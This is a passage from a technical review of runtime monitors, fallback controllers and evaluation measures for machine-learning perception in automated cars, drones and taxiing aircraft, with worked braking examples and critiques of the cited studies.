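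Suppose the car in the running example is driving at 50 km/h and detects an object 30 m ahead in its lane. The object is either a vehicle moving at the same speed or something stationary. With the braking values from the earlier RSS example, the safe distance is 22.8 m for the moving vehicle and 34.9 m for the stationary object. The car may keep its speed if the detector reports only "vehicle moving at 50 km/h", but it has to slow down if S contains both possibilities. Once new measurements rule out a stationary object, S shrinks and the car may speed up again.

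The required confidence depends on what the car uses the information for. Czarnecki proposes these requirements as an example:

| Information | Precision | Permitted error rate | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything obstructs the lane, and how far away it is | distance within 5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Whether the obstruction is stationary or a vehicle ahead | distance within 25 cm, speed within 0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |

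The car can do without the information in the second row for a while by treating every obstruction as stationary, but it always needs information on whether the lane is clear.

An error rate of 10⁻⁹ is extremely hard to demonstrate. If it applies to each image, and the car takes ten images a second, it allows one error in about 28,000 hours of driving. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test for about 83,000 hours without an error. Czarnecki concludes that developers could not yet assure ML to the level that collision avoidance requires, and that ML was more useful for anticipating risks early. His slides predate the publication of *PURSS*, but a better detector would not shorten the test.

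The method also needs a way to decide which descriptions belong in S. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) takes the smallest set of valid states whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold θ. Suppose a detector gives an object at the kerb a probability of 0.60 for a post, 0.30 for a pedestrian and 0.10 for a bin. With θ = 0.85, the set contains the post and the pedestrian, and the car slows down. If the detector instead gives the post a probability of 0.97, the set contains only the post. According to the paper, θ equals the chance of including the true state only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that events given a probability of 97% happen 97% of the time.

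One remedy is to stop using the model's probabilities when they seem unreliable. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) measures the perception model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. As uncertainty rises, one version of the method moves the probabilities toward equal values for every state, and above 0.5 it ignores the model's output. In the kerb example, this would put the pedestrian back into the set. But it works only if the measured uncertainty is high when the model is wrong, and for overconfident errors it is low.

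The set can also be larger than necessary if it includes every remote possibility. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer choose how much risk to accept. The method limits the probability that the car applies a shorter safe distance than it should.

In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, suppose the error in the front car's measured speed follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The safe distance is 45.9 m with a risk threshold of 1% and 53.1 m with a threshold of 10⁻⁹. The stricter threshold would add only about 7 m, but real perception errors do not reliably follow a normal distribution that far from the average. A detector that occasionally mistakes a parked lorry for a moving one makes much larger errors than a normal distribution predicts.

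### Making the controller supply evidence

Chow and colleagues propose certified control, which lets the main controller use complex ML but requires it to submit a certificate justifying each action. The certificate contains the proposed action, the sensor data that support it and, if needed, an interpretation of the data. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose which measurements to submit but cannot invent or alter them. A separate monitor checks the certificate and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence is insufficient.

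The design works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The controller shows that the lane ahead is clear by selecting laser points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the light on its way there. The monitor checks that the points cover the full width and height of the lane, include every row of the laser scan within it, and leave no horizontal gap that is too wide.

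In snow, the controller filters out the reflections from snowflakes and submits the remaining points. The monitor's check does not depend on how the filter works. If the filter removes a real obstacle, it leaves a gap in the points, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, dropping confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the path was clear. They then changed the filter so that it wrongly removed plastic cables representing fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231, although the controller contained no ML. The average certificate was about 3 kilobytes, and checking it took tens of milliseconds.

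The permitted gap determines what the monitor can miss. Chow and colleagues chose a value that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m. At 96 m, the certificate can therefore rule out a car ahead but not a motorcycle. At 40 m, the same angle spans about 38 cm, so a pedestrian standing sideways could fit into a gap. Placing the points closer together would solve this, but it would make the certificate larger and slower to check. A thin horizontal obstacle, such as a parking barrier, can also lie between two rows of the scan, where no selection of points will reveal it.

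Chow and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane markings. The controller submits the camera image and the two lines it has identified as lane markings. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses simple image processing to check that they match markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane detections. It also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Checking took an average of 0.18 seconds on a laptop, or almost two frames at ten frames per second.

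A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking and might pass both checks. A third kind of certificate therefore includes laser points to show that the markings lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate. However, the monitor relied on the controller to identify the ground, so an error in that step could still make the monitor's decision wrong.

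Chow and colleagues trust the lane certificate less than the laser one, because lane markings are a social convention whose meaning does not follow from physical measurements. Similarly, laser points can show that the lane is empty now, but not that a pedestrian at the kerb will stay there.

The experiments show that the design can work, but Chow and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor any error rates. The monitor judged each certificate on its own, so a briefly hidden lane marking counted as missing even if earlier images had shown it clearly. The car must also still react safely when a certificate is rejected. If heavy snow leaves too few usable laser points, the car has to slow or stop, even though the road may be clear.

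### Principle and engineering cost

Scale and retraining are mainly engineering problems that take time and money to solve. Engineers can divide a large model into smaller ones, and they can repeat the hazard analysis and tests after an update. Measurement errors of known size are also manageable, because the vehicle can keep a larger distance to allow for them. Observing an obstacle already in the lane is also largely a matter of time and money, since denser laser scans leave smaller gaps between points.

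The lack of a specification is a fundamental problem, because more computing power will not produce a formal definition of a pedestrian. The evidence that a detector recognises pedestrians therefore has to remain statistical. That evidence applies only to conditions like those in the test, so a probability that is well calibrated on familiar streets may be wrong on an unfamiliar one. The lack of a margin is also fundamental for the label itself, although a slower car can usually tolerate a sudden change of label.

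No sensor can measure whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. Human drivers accept some risk from this uncertainty when they pass people on the pavement at 50 km/h. An automated car has to run a similar risk or drive more slowly, and a safety rule cannot remove that choice.

Formal rules are therefore best suited to keeping enough free space ahead of the car, which sensors can measure without identifying objects. ML labels can safely make the car more cautious than these rules require, as long as it slows gently. A label that lets the car be less cautious, such as "post" for an object at the kerb, needs much stronger evidence.

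## Can the two kinds of reaction be combined?

A car can try to correct its perception while it still has room to stop, and brake if the attempt fails. In the running example, this leaves about 1.2 seconds for the correction. The system needs a signal to stop trying and a fallback that works even if the correction has failed.

### A lidar check that can inform or brake

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea behind the Simplex architecture to perception. The main driving software is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source system, which detects objects with neural networks. A separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that uses no machine learning. It separates the ground from the obstacles standing on it and draws boxes around them, but does not classify them.

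The safety layer compares its list of obstacles with Apollo's. If Apollo has missed one, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop. The answer selects the reaction. In Synergistic Redundancy, a closely related version of the design, the safety layer can react in four ways:

| Situation | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit | emergency braking |
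| Apollo has missed an obstacle that poses no collision risk | report the obstacle to Apollo and drive on |
| Haze shortens the range of the lidar | lower the speed limit |
| The air is too thick for the lidar even at low speed, but no missed obstacle is known | ask Apollo for a safe stop, such as pulling over |

Reporting the obstacle may let the main detector correct its output. The detector can process the reported region first, at a higher resolution or with more computing time, much as the emergency-landing drone does with its landing zones.

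The car in the running example needs 1.9 seconds to stop if it brakes at 7.5 m/s², the value in Bansal and colleagues' simulation. At constant speed it would cover 26 m in that time, so a stationary pedestrian becomes critical at about 26 m. The main detector therefore has about one second to find the pedestrian before the safety layer brakes. The calculation also allows for obstacle movement, which would make the safety layer brake earlier.

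Depth Clustering follows fixed geometric rules, so Bansal and colleagues could work out what it is certain to detect. For the simulated lidar, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034,

with both in metres. The obstacle also has to be wider than the gap between neighbouring laser beams, and nothing in the air may block the beams. The highest speed at which the car can still stop in time is

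v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the detection distance minus a safety margin of 0.1 m. Bansal and colleagues set L to 0.01 seconds and calculated the limit for the back of a saloon car. The other two rows apply their formulas to people.

| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 47 m | 95 km/h |
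| Back of a saloon car | 0.75 m | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Person lying on the road | 0.3 m | 9 m | 41 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the car needs 13 m to stop, so it might not stop before reaching someone lying on the road. The lidar may detect that person from farther away, but the guarantee does not cover detection at that distance.

The limit also depends on the assumed delay. In the tests, the safety layer took up to 38 milliseconds to detect an obstacle and up to 10 to handle a fault, compared with the 10 milliseconds assumed for both together. A delay of 48 milliseconds would lower the saloon car's limit only from 64 to 63 km/h. The brakes' response time matters more. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, as in Forrai and colleagues' test vehicle, the limit would be 56 km/h.

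Haze and fog lower the car's maximum speed much further. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb divides the lidar's range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog. A range of 100 m shrinks to 10 m in haze, which limits the car to 44 km/h, and to 1 m in dense fog, which limits it to 13 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public set of Waymo recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 cases by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, so they counted no obstacles as missed. The result is strong for clear weather, although the researchers judged the doubtful cases of their own system.

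They then tested the whole design in simulation. The car started 10 m to 100 m behind a stationary vehicle, at speeds from 5 m/s to 40 m/s, and they made the system treat the vehicle as missed. They ran each of the 80 combinations of distance and speed ten times. Only three of the eight speeds were below the calculated limit of 17.7 m/s. At those speeds, the worst outcomes were the same as for a car that braked fully from the start.

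The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the lane. It also rests on a proof for only the step of the algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps that filter out false detections have no such proof.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If Apollo misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. They argue that hitting the deer may be the best option if avoiding it would cause a worse crash with other vehicles, and that the safety layer cannot assess this trade-off. Because the safety layer reacts only to missed objects, it does not intervene when Apollo detects a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that they will stay on the pavement.

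### Voting, switching and stopping

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a longer sequence of reactions. Their system first tries to repair the list of objects, can then switch to perception without ML, and stops the car if necessary.

Several ML models, working with different sensors, each produce a list of objects. A monitor compares the lists within a zone around the car, and the size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor ignores differences outside the zone so that the system does not react to distant objects that only one sensor can reach. Inside the zone, it compares each object's class, distance and size. If one model differs from the others by more than a limit taken from the hazard analysis, a voter excludes that model and the system merges the remaining lists.

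A second monitor detects scenes unlike the training data. Voting does not help in such scenes because all the ML models may be wrong, so this monitor's flag switches the car to a lidar method that groups nearby points and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue with restrictions or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A remote operator can also change the driving mode or stop the car.

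Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scenario, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera model labelled it as a truck and the lidar model assigned it no class, so the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. The stop was reasonable because the box was really there. But the test could not show whether voting works, since two models that disagree cannot form a majority.

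In the other scenario, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor had not been trained on this posture, so it raised a flag and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model with the recorded scene and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person, and the monitor raised no flag. This does not show that the model would recognise someone lying in a different street or in different clothes. Without a flag, there was also no emergency stop, so the person's safety now depends on how the main planner responds to the detection.

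Aslam and colleagues mention extensive vehicle testing in their abstract, but their evaluation consists of these two staged scenarios, and they give no error rates. They state that they have not yet validated the switch to perception without ML, the part that distinguishes their design from an ordinary emergency stop.

The voting rule can also exclude a model that is right, because an object inside the zone enters the merged list only if a majority of the models confirm it. If two camera models miss a pedestrian in the dark and a lidar model detects the pedestrian, the voter excludes the lidar model. The car is then safe only if the disagreement itself makes it slow down. In Perception Simplex, by contrast, a single lidar detection is enough to trigger the brakes.

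### Keeping a way out at every step

Switching to a fallback after a flag works only if the fallback is still possible. A drone above a busy road cannot safely land there, even if its monitor detects the camera failure immediately.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with a form of model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller predicts how the vehicle would respond to different sequences of commands over a short distance ahead and chooses the best sequence that satisfies all constraints. It carries out only the first command, then takes new measurements and plans again.

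Sinha and colleagues require the controller to find two plans at every step. The normal plan may use the ML perception component. The fallback plan may use only measurements that do not depend on ML, such as speed. It must bring the vehicle to a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without ML perception. For the drone, these are the states in which it has landed away from the road.

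The added constraints are

- R_k(x̂, u^F) ⊆ X for every step k from 0 to T,
- R_{T+1}(x̂, u^F) ⊆ X_R, and
- u_0 = u_0^F.

Here x̂ is the state estimated by perception, u is the normal plan and u^F the fallback plan. R_k is the set of states the vehicle could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, allowing for disturbances such as wind and for perception errors up to a chosen bound. X is the set of safe states and X_R is the recovery set. The vehicle therefore stays safe throughout the fallback plan and reaches the recovery set at step T + 1.

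The last constraint makes both plans begin with the same command. If no flag follows, the controller plans again. If a flag follows, the vehicle has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest.

A car approaching a level crossing shows the effect. Suppose the recovery set is standing still anywhere except on the rails, and the car drives at 30 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop before the rails until it is 5.8 m away. After that, its fallback must be to drive across and stop on the other side. A car 4.5 m long therefore may not pass the 5.8 m mark unless at least 4.5 m of road is free beyond the crossing. If a queue fills that space, the car waits, even though its perception is working.

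In one simulation, a drone used a camera to land, and the camera's position estimate failed after 1.5 seconds. An ordinary MPC controller crashed the drone, while the fallback-safe controller aborted the landing and flew it up into open space. In another simulation, the drone had to cross a 2 m strip representing a road. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone before the strip until it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to land on the road. Both simulations gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the detection of failures.

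A real monitor needs a threshold, and Sinha and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past examples into a bound on the error rate. They recorded the monitor's score at the first excessive perception error in each calibration run. In operation, the monitor compares the current score with these recorded scores. If there are n of them and the designer chooses a risk level δ, the probability of missing the first excessive error is at most

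δ + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 recorded errors and δ = 4%, the bound is 5%. With 19 or fewer recorded errors, the monitor would have to flag everything to guarantee 5%.

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 clear morning images estimated the aircraft's position on the runway, but the weather in the tests could turn to rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With an allowed risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed, and the other stops were unnecessary.

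This system cannot return to normal operation after a flag, whereas Cofer's taxiing system can resume after slowing or stopping. An aircraft that stopped unnecessarily on a runway would therefore stay there until someone intervened.

The guarantee also applies only if the conditions in service come from the same mix as the calibration runs. It still holds if the aircraft meets rain that its perception network never saw in training, provided that the calibration runs included such rain. If the aircraft meets volcanic ash and the calibration runs included none, the bound no longer holds, and nobody can tightly calculate how much weaker the guarantee becomes without further assumptions.

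### Slowing down while a language model decides

Many unusual objects are harmless, and a vehicle that abandoned its trip for each of them would achieve little. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) presents AESOP, in which a fast detector flags anomalies and a slower large language model then assesses whether they matter for safety.

The language model takes time to respond. In the experiments, the drone slows down and descends during this time. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone continues to its goal. Otherwise, it lands in a recovery area.

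The fallback-safe controller failed in the same drone example because it did not allow for the delay between the flag and the language model's answer. During that delay, the drone kept moving and the set of feasible recovery plans changed. AESOP plans for the delay, and the drone reached the chosen landing area every time, with the anomaly appearing at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds. This result follows from the planner's design. It shows that the landing area remained reachable, but not whether the language model's answer about the anomaly was correct.

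The same approach could help the car in the running example. Suppose the language model takes 2 seconds to answer. At constant speed, the car covers 28 m in that time and can no longer stop in time. If it instead slows at 2 m/s² when the flag appears and brakes at 6 m/s² after the answer, it stops about 1 m before the pedestrian, allowing for a 0.5-second delay each time before the brakes act. If the answer takes 3 seconds, even a car that slows gently reaches the pedestrian before the hard braking begins.

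The planner therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats a missing answer as a hazard. A wrong answer is harder to handle, because a second ML component that can cancel false alarms can also cancel true ones. If the language model classifies a real hazard as harmless, the vehicle returns to normal speed with the problem unsolved.

### Judging whether a missed object matters

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a neural network that estimates whether a missed object makes the car's plan unsafe.

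SPARQ needs the perception monitor to supply the estimated position and velocity of the missed object, not just a flag. It combines this with the perceived scene, the road map and the car's plan, and rates the plan as safe, risky or critical. It can rate about 256 plans together in 0.024 seconds. If the current plan is unsafe, the system needs another 0.006 seconds to propose a better one. A car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre during the two steps combined.

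This partly combines the two reactions. The system uses information about the missed object to correct its description of the scene, then uses the corrected description to change the plan. If the current plan is still safe, the car continues with it.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained SPARQ on recorded traffic from Las Vegas. They removed a road user from a scene and ran a planner on the incomplete scene. Then they put the road user back and scored the resulting plans with a ranked set of rules. Avoiding a collision came first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. SPARQ learned to predict these scores without running the slower rule-based calculation.

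They compared it with reachability-based methods, which work out everywhere a missed vehicle could go. One assumes the missed vehicle keeps its speed, another allows it to accelerate or brake, and a third assumes both vehicles steer toward a collision. The table shows the results for critical plans.

| Method | Critical plans it identified | Share of its critical ratings that were right |
|---|---|---|
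| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachability at constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Reachability with changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Both vehicles steer toward a collision | 94% | 23% |

SPARQ raised far fewer false alarms, but it failed to rate 8% of critical plans as critical. Reachability with changing speed missed only 1%, but 70% of its warnings were wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues show two examples of repaired plans. In both, reachability would have left stopping as the only safe plan, while SPARQ found a lane change in one and a path around the missed vehicle in the other. The second path led off the road, and SPARQ correctly rated it as risky.

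The extra warnings from reachability are therefore acceptable only where an unnecessary stop costs little, such as on an empty road.

The comparison also gives SPARQ an advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues scored the test plans with the same kind of vehicle model they had used for the training data, while the reachability methods used a different one. They say this difference is why even the cautious methods missed some critical cases.

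In the tests, SPARQ received the actual state of the removed road user. Many monitors, such as the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, cannot supply that. A monitor that gives a position will still sometimes miss a road user. If it catches 80% of missed pedestrians and SPARQ identifies 92% of the resulting critical plans, the two together catch only about 74%, assuming their errors are independent.

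SPARQ is also an ML component with its own training set. Chakraborty and colleagues leave its behaviour in unfamiliar places, and with unfamiliar driving styles, to future work. A flag for an unfamiliar scene might therefore trigger SPARQ in the conditions where it is least reliable. A simple braking rule that can overrule SPARQ would limit this risk, but it would bring back some of the unnecessary stops.

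### When the main path and the fallback fail together

Suppose the main perception path and the fallback each fail in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in one situation in a million. But if 5% of each path's failures have a common cause, both fail in about 51 situations in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the common causes, so improving either path on its own does little to reduce it.

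A shared sensor is the most obvious common cause. In Aslam and colleagues' design, the lidar supplies both one of the ML models and the non-ML fallback. If the lidar fails, the voter loses one of its models and the system loses its fallback. Replacing ML with geometry protects against errors in a model, but not against a faulty sensor. Perception Simplex has a similar weakness in fog, because its safety layer relies on lidar alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding verifiable algorithms for other types of sensor.

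Sensors can also share a reference point. Aslam and colleagues calibrate all their sensors relative to the car's rear axle so that the object lists are comparable. If the software uses a wrong value for the distance from the axle to the front bumper, every object seems closer or further away than it is. The lists still agree, so a consistency check does not detect the error.

Shared training data makes an ensemble of detectors less useful, but an out-of-distribution monitor should learn from the same images as the perception model. Sinha and colleagues trained their monitor on the same clear morning images as the perception network.

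But a monitor of this kind cannot reveal mistakes in the data it shares with the detector. Suppose the people who labelled the training images often left out wheelchair users. The detector learns not to detect them, and the monitor raises no flag because it classifies images of them as familiar.

Planners and the components that check them can also share assumptions. The rules behind SPARQ's training data assume that pedestrians keep walking at a constant velocity. If the main planner uses the same assumption, it fails for both when a pedestrian suddenly turns toward the car.

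The two paths may also depend on the same computer and clock. In the simulation of Synergistic Redundancy, Apollo and the safety layer ran on one machine, and Bansal and colleagues leave separating them to future work. When they crashed the main software at the start of a run, the safety layer braked, but a crash of the whole machine would have stopped the safety layer too.

Bansal and colleagues also assume that messages arrive on time and that the data are always fresh. At 50 km/h, a timing error of 0.1 seconds shifts a stationary obstacle by 1.4 m relative to the car. If only one layer has the error, the two lists may no longer match, and the car may brake for an obstacle that Apollo has detected. If both layers use the same wrong time, the lists match but are both wrong. A stopped clock is worse, because old data can keep looking new.

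A safety layer with its own computer, power supply and timer can at least detect when messages stop arriving. For example, it could slow the car after 0.2 seconds without a message, during which the car moves 3 m. It still needs its own sensor to determine how hard to brake, and brakes that work without the failed computer.

Fallback-safe MPC depends less on fresh data because it makes the fallback plan before the monitor raises a flag. The vehicle can follow the plan without the camera, but the plan starts from the last trusted position. In the drone simulations, the position estimate was within a box 10 cm wide while the camera worked, and could be anywhere in a 20 m range after it failed. If the flag comes a few steps late, the drone may already have planned a landing from the wrong place. An aircraft that only has to brake on a straight runway depends much less on its last position estimate.

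## How is a reaction tested, and what have tests found?

Suppose a monitor flags the pedestrian detector in the running example and the car brakes hard. If the detector has missed a pedestrian in the lane, braking prevents a crash. If it has missed somebody on the far pavement, braking only delays the car. If the detector's list was correct and a lorry is following closely, braking can cause a crash. A test of how accurately the monitor detects errors would score the first two cases the same, because the monitor caught an error in both.

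To test a reaction, researchers have to find out what the vehicle does after the flag, which stored images rarely show. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed several safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that depend on outcomes. After each ML output, they add up a safety score for everything that happens until the end of the drive. They call this total the safety return, S. The mission return, M, does the same for progress on the task. They then compare the system without a monitor (S₀, M₀), the system with the monitor and its reaction (Sₘ, Mₘ), and a system with perfect perception (S\*):

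- Safety Gain: SG = E[Sₘ − S₀]
- Residual Hazard: RH = E[S\* − Sₘ]
- Availability Cost: AC = E[M₀ − Mₘ]

E is the average over all situations the system may meet, weighted by their likelihood. A good monitor has a high Safety Gain and low values for the other two. Safety Gain is negative if the monitor and its reaction do more harm than good.

When the first two measures are added, Sₘ cancels out:

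SG + RH = E[S\* − S₀].

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored system, which does not depend on the monitor. Any two monitors tested on the same scenarios with the same ML model must therefore have the same sum, so readers can check published results by comparing the sums. In an image-classification test by Guerin and colleagues, two monitors had sums of 0.324 and 0.325, a difference due to rounding.

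The table applies the measures to five invented scenarios, all equally likely. The reaction to a flag is a hard stop that ends the trip. Safety is 1 if the car does not crash and 0 if it does, and the mission score is 1 if the car completes its trip.

| Scenario | Flag | Safety without monitor | Safety with monitor | Safety with perfect perception | Mission without monitor | Mission with monitor |
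|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian in the lane | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed pedestrian in the lane | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed pedestrian on the far pavement | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct list, lorry close behind | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct list, empty road | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The monitor prevents one crash and causes another, so the Safety Gain is (1 − 1)/5 = 0. The Residual Hazard is 2/5 = 0.4. The two add up to 0.4, which is the crash rate without the monitor (two crashes in five scenarios). The Availability Cost is also 0.4, because the car abandons two trips it would have completed. Yet the monitor caught two of the three detection errors and raised only one false alarm.

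Now suppose the car reacts to the same flags by slowing at 2 m/s² and driving on if nothing happens. It still hits the pedestrian in the first scenario, but the lorry driver has time to respond and the car completes both of the trips it had abandoned. The Safety Gain is still 0, but the Availability Cost falls from 0.4 to 0. The detection accuracy is the same for both reactions. (A score of 0 or 1 also hides a benefit of slowing, which is that the car hits the pedestrian at a lower speed.)

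Nobody can calculate these averages for every possible situation, so researchers use a limited set of tests and approximate the returns. The simplest approximation counts every flagged error as a gain in safety and every false alarm as a loss of availability. Dividing a classifier's Safety Gain by its share of wrong outputs then gives the share of errors the monitor caught. This approximation treats all errors as equally dangerous, but Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a 30 speed-limit sign as a 20 is less severe than misreading a stop sign as a 30.

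### The pedestrian-avoidance experiment

Guerin and colleagues compared this simple scoring with simulated accidents. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car drives along a city street until a pedestrian suddenly steps out between parked cars. The YOLOv5 object detector detects pedestrians in the camera image, and the car stops if the box around a pedestrian overlaps a fixed danger zone in front of the car.

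The monitor has two modules. One measures the contrast of the image and raises a flag if it falls below a threshold, as it might in fog or when the camera is out of focus. The other checks whether the boxes in successive images are consistent. It raises a flag if, for example, a box suddenly appears in front of the car, because this can indicate a ghost detection. The car stops immediately if either module raises a flag.

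The researchers ran 53 simulations of up to 220 images each, with twelve kinds of image damage, including smoke, sun flare, rain, missing blocks of pixels and noise. In one evaluation, they compared the detector's boxes with the correct ones and counted an image as an error if any box was missing or false. In the other, they measured safety by collisions with the pedestrian and availability by the time the car spent moving.

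| Scoring method | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Simulated accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good by the first method, since it flagged about three quarters of the images with errors and only 6.5% of all images were false alarms. By the second method, it prevented half of the accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time.

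The two availability figures differ so much because a single flag stopped the car for the rest of the simulation. The monitor flagged about a quarter of all images (0.187 + 0.065). The first method counts most of these flags as successes because the detector had made some error, but the car stopped even when that error was harmless.

The safety result is based on few collisions. The pedestrian was hit in 15% of the 53 unmonitored simulations, or about eight, and the monitor prevented about four of these collisions. For four out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion prevented is 16% to 84%.

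The experiment probably overstates the safety benefit, because the simulated car stops from one image to the next, whereas a real car at 50 km/h needs at least 12 m to stop. It probably also overstates the loss of availability, because a real car could drive on once the flag had cleared.

The scenario also shows that the choice of reaction matters. When a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, the consistency check can flag the detection as false because the box appears suddenly in front of the car. Stopping is the right response to that flag. If the system discarded the box instead, the car could ignore a real pedestrian. Guerin and colleagues tested only the stopping response.

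Tests of the emergency-landing drone found a similar gap. The full-resolution check removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by the unsafe landing zones it rejected, but only about a third when measured by the zone where the drone would finally have landed. The second figure is lower because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one.

### Cancelling suspicious outputs

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues tested one of the simplest perception-level reactions, cancelling the classifier's output after a flag. They used 79 datasets made from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects. The datasets included unknown classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as snow and fog, and adversarial attacks.

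One study compared three monitors. The first rebuilds the input image and flags it if the result differs too much from the original. The second records the range of activations inside the network during training and flags images whose activations fall outside that range. The third adjusts the network's confidence scores to make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for random guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. On unknown classes, scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. The image-rebuilding monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in dense fog. The paper concludes that the monitors are no more accurate than a random one, which describes the overall pattern, although a few results were much better than chance.

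Cancelling outputs made the system worse on familiar images because the monitors cancelled too many correct classifications. On German traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. On the everyday objects, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The benchmark does not show what a car would do without the classification, so the effect on safety remains unknown.

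The benchmark is five years old and used a small, simple network. Newer monitors can do better than chance. The 2026 monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues did, although it helped much less in rain, snow or fog. Neither the benchmark nor the 2026 study tested driving.

### A monitor made of fuzzy rules

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the three measures to a monitor that learns human-readable rules, such as "if the conditions resemble this overcast city street, the detector is unreliable". The rules are fuzzy because images can resemble an example to varying degrees. The monitor learned ten groups of conditions from 6,127 road images and classified two as unreliable. Engineers can exclude such groups from the operational design domain, which is harder to do with the internal activations of a neural network.

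Salvi and colleagues then compared the monitor with a random monitor and three standard classifiers. The table covers only the dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
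| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others did, but its Safety Gain in this test was zero. A monitor that never raised a flag would have had the same Safety Gain and no Availability Cost. They argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. The neural-network monitor reduced the remaining hazard, but it flagged about three quarters of the images to do so.

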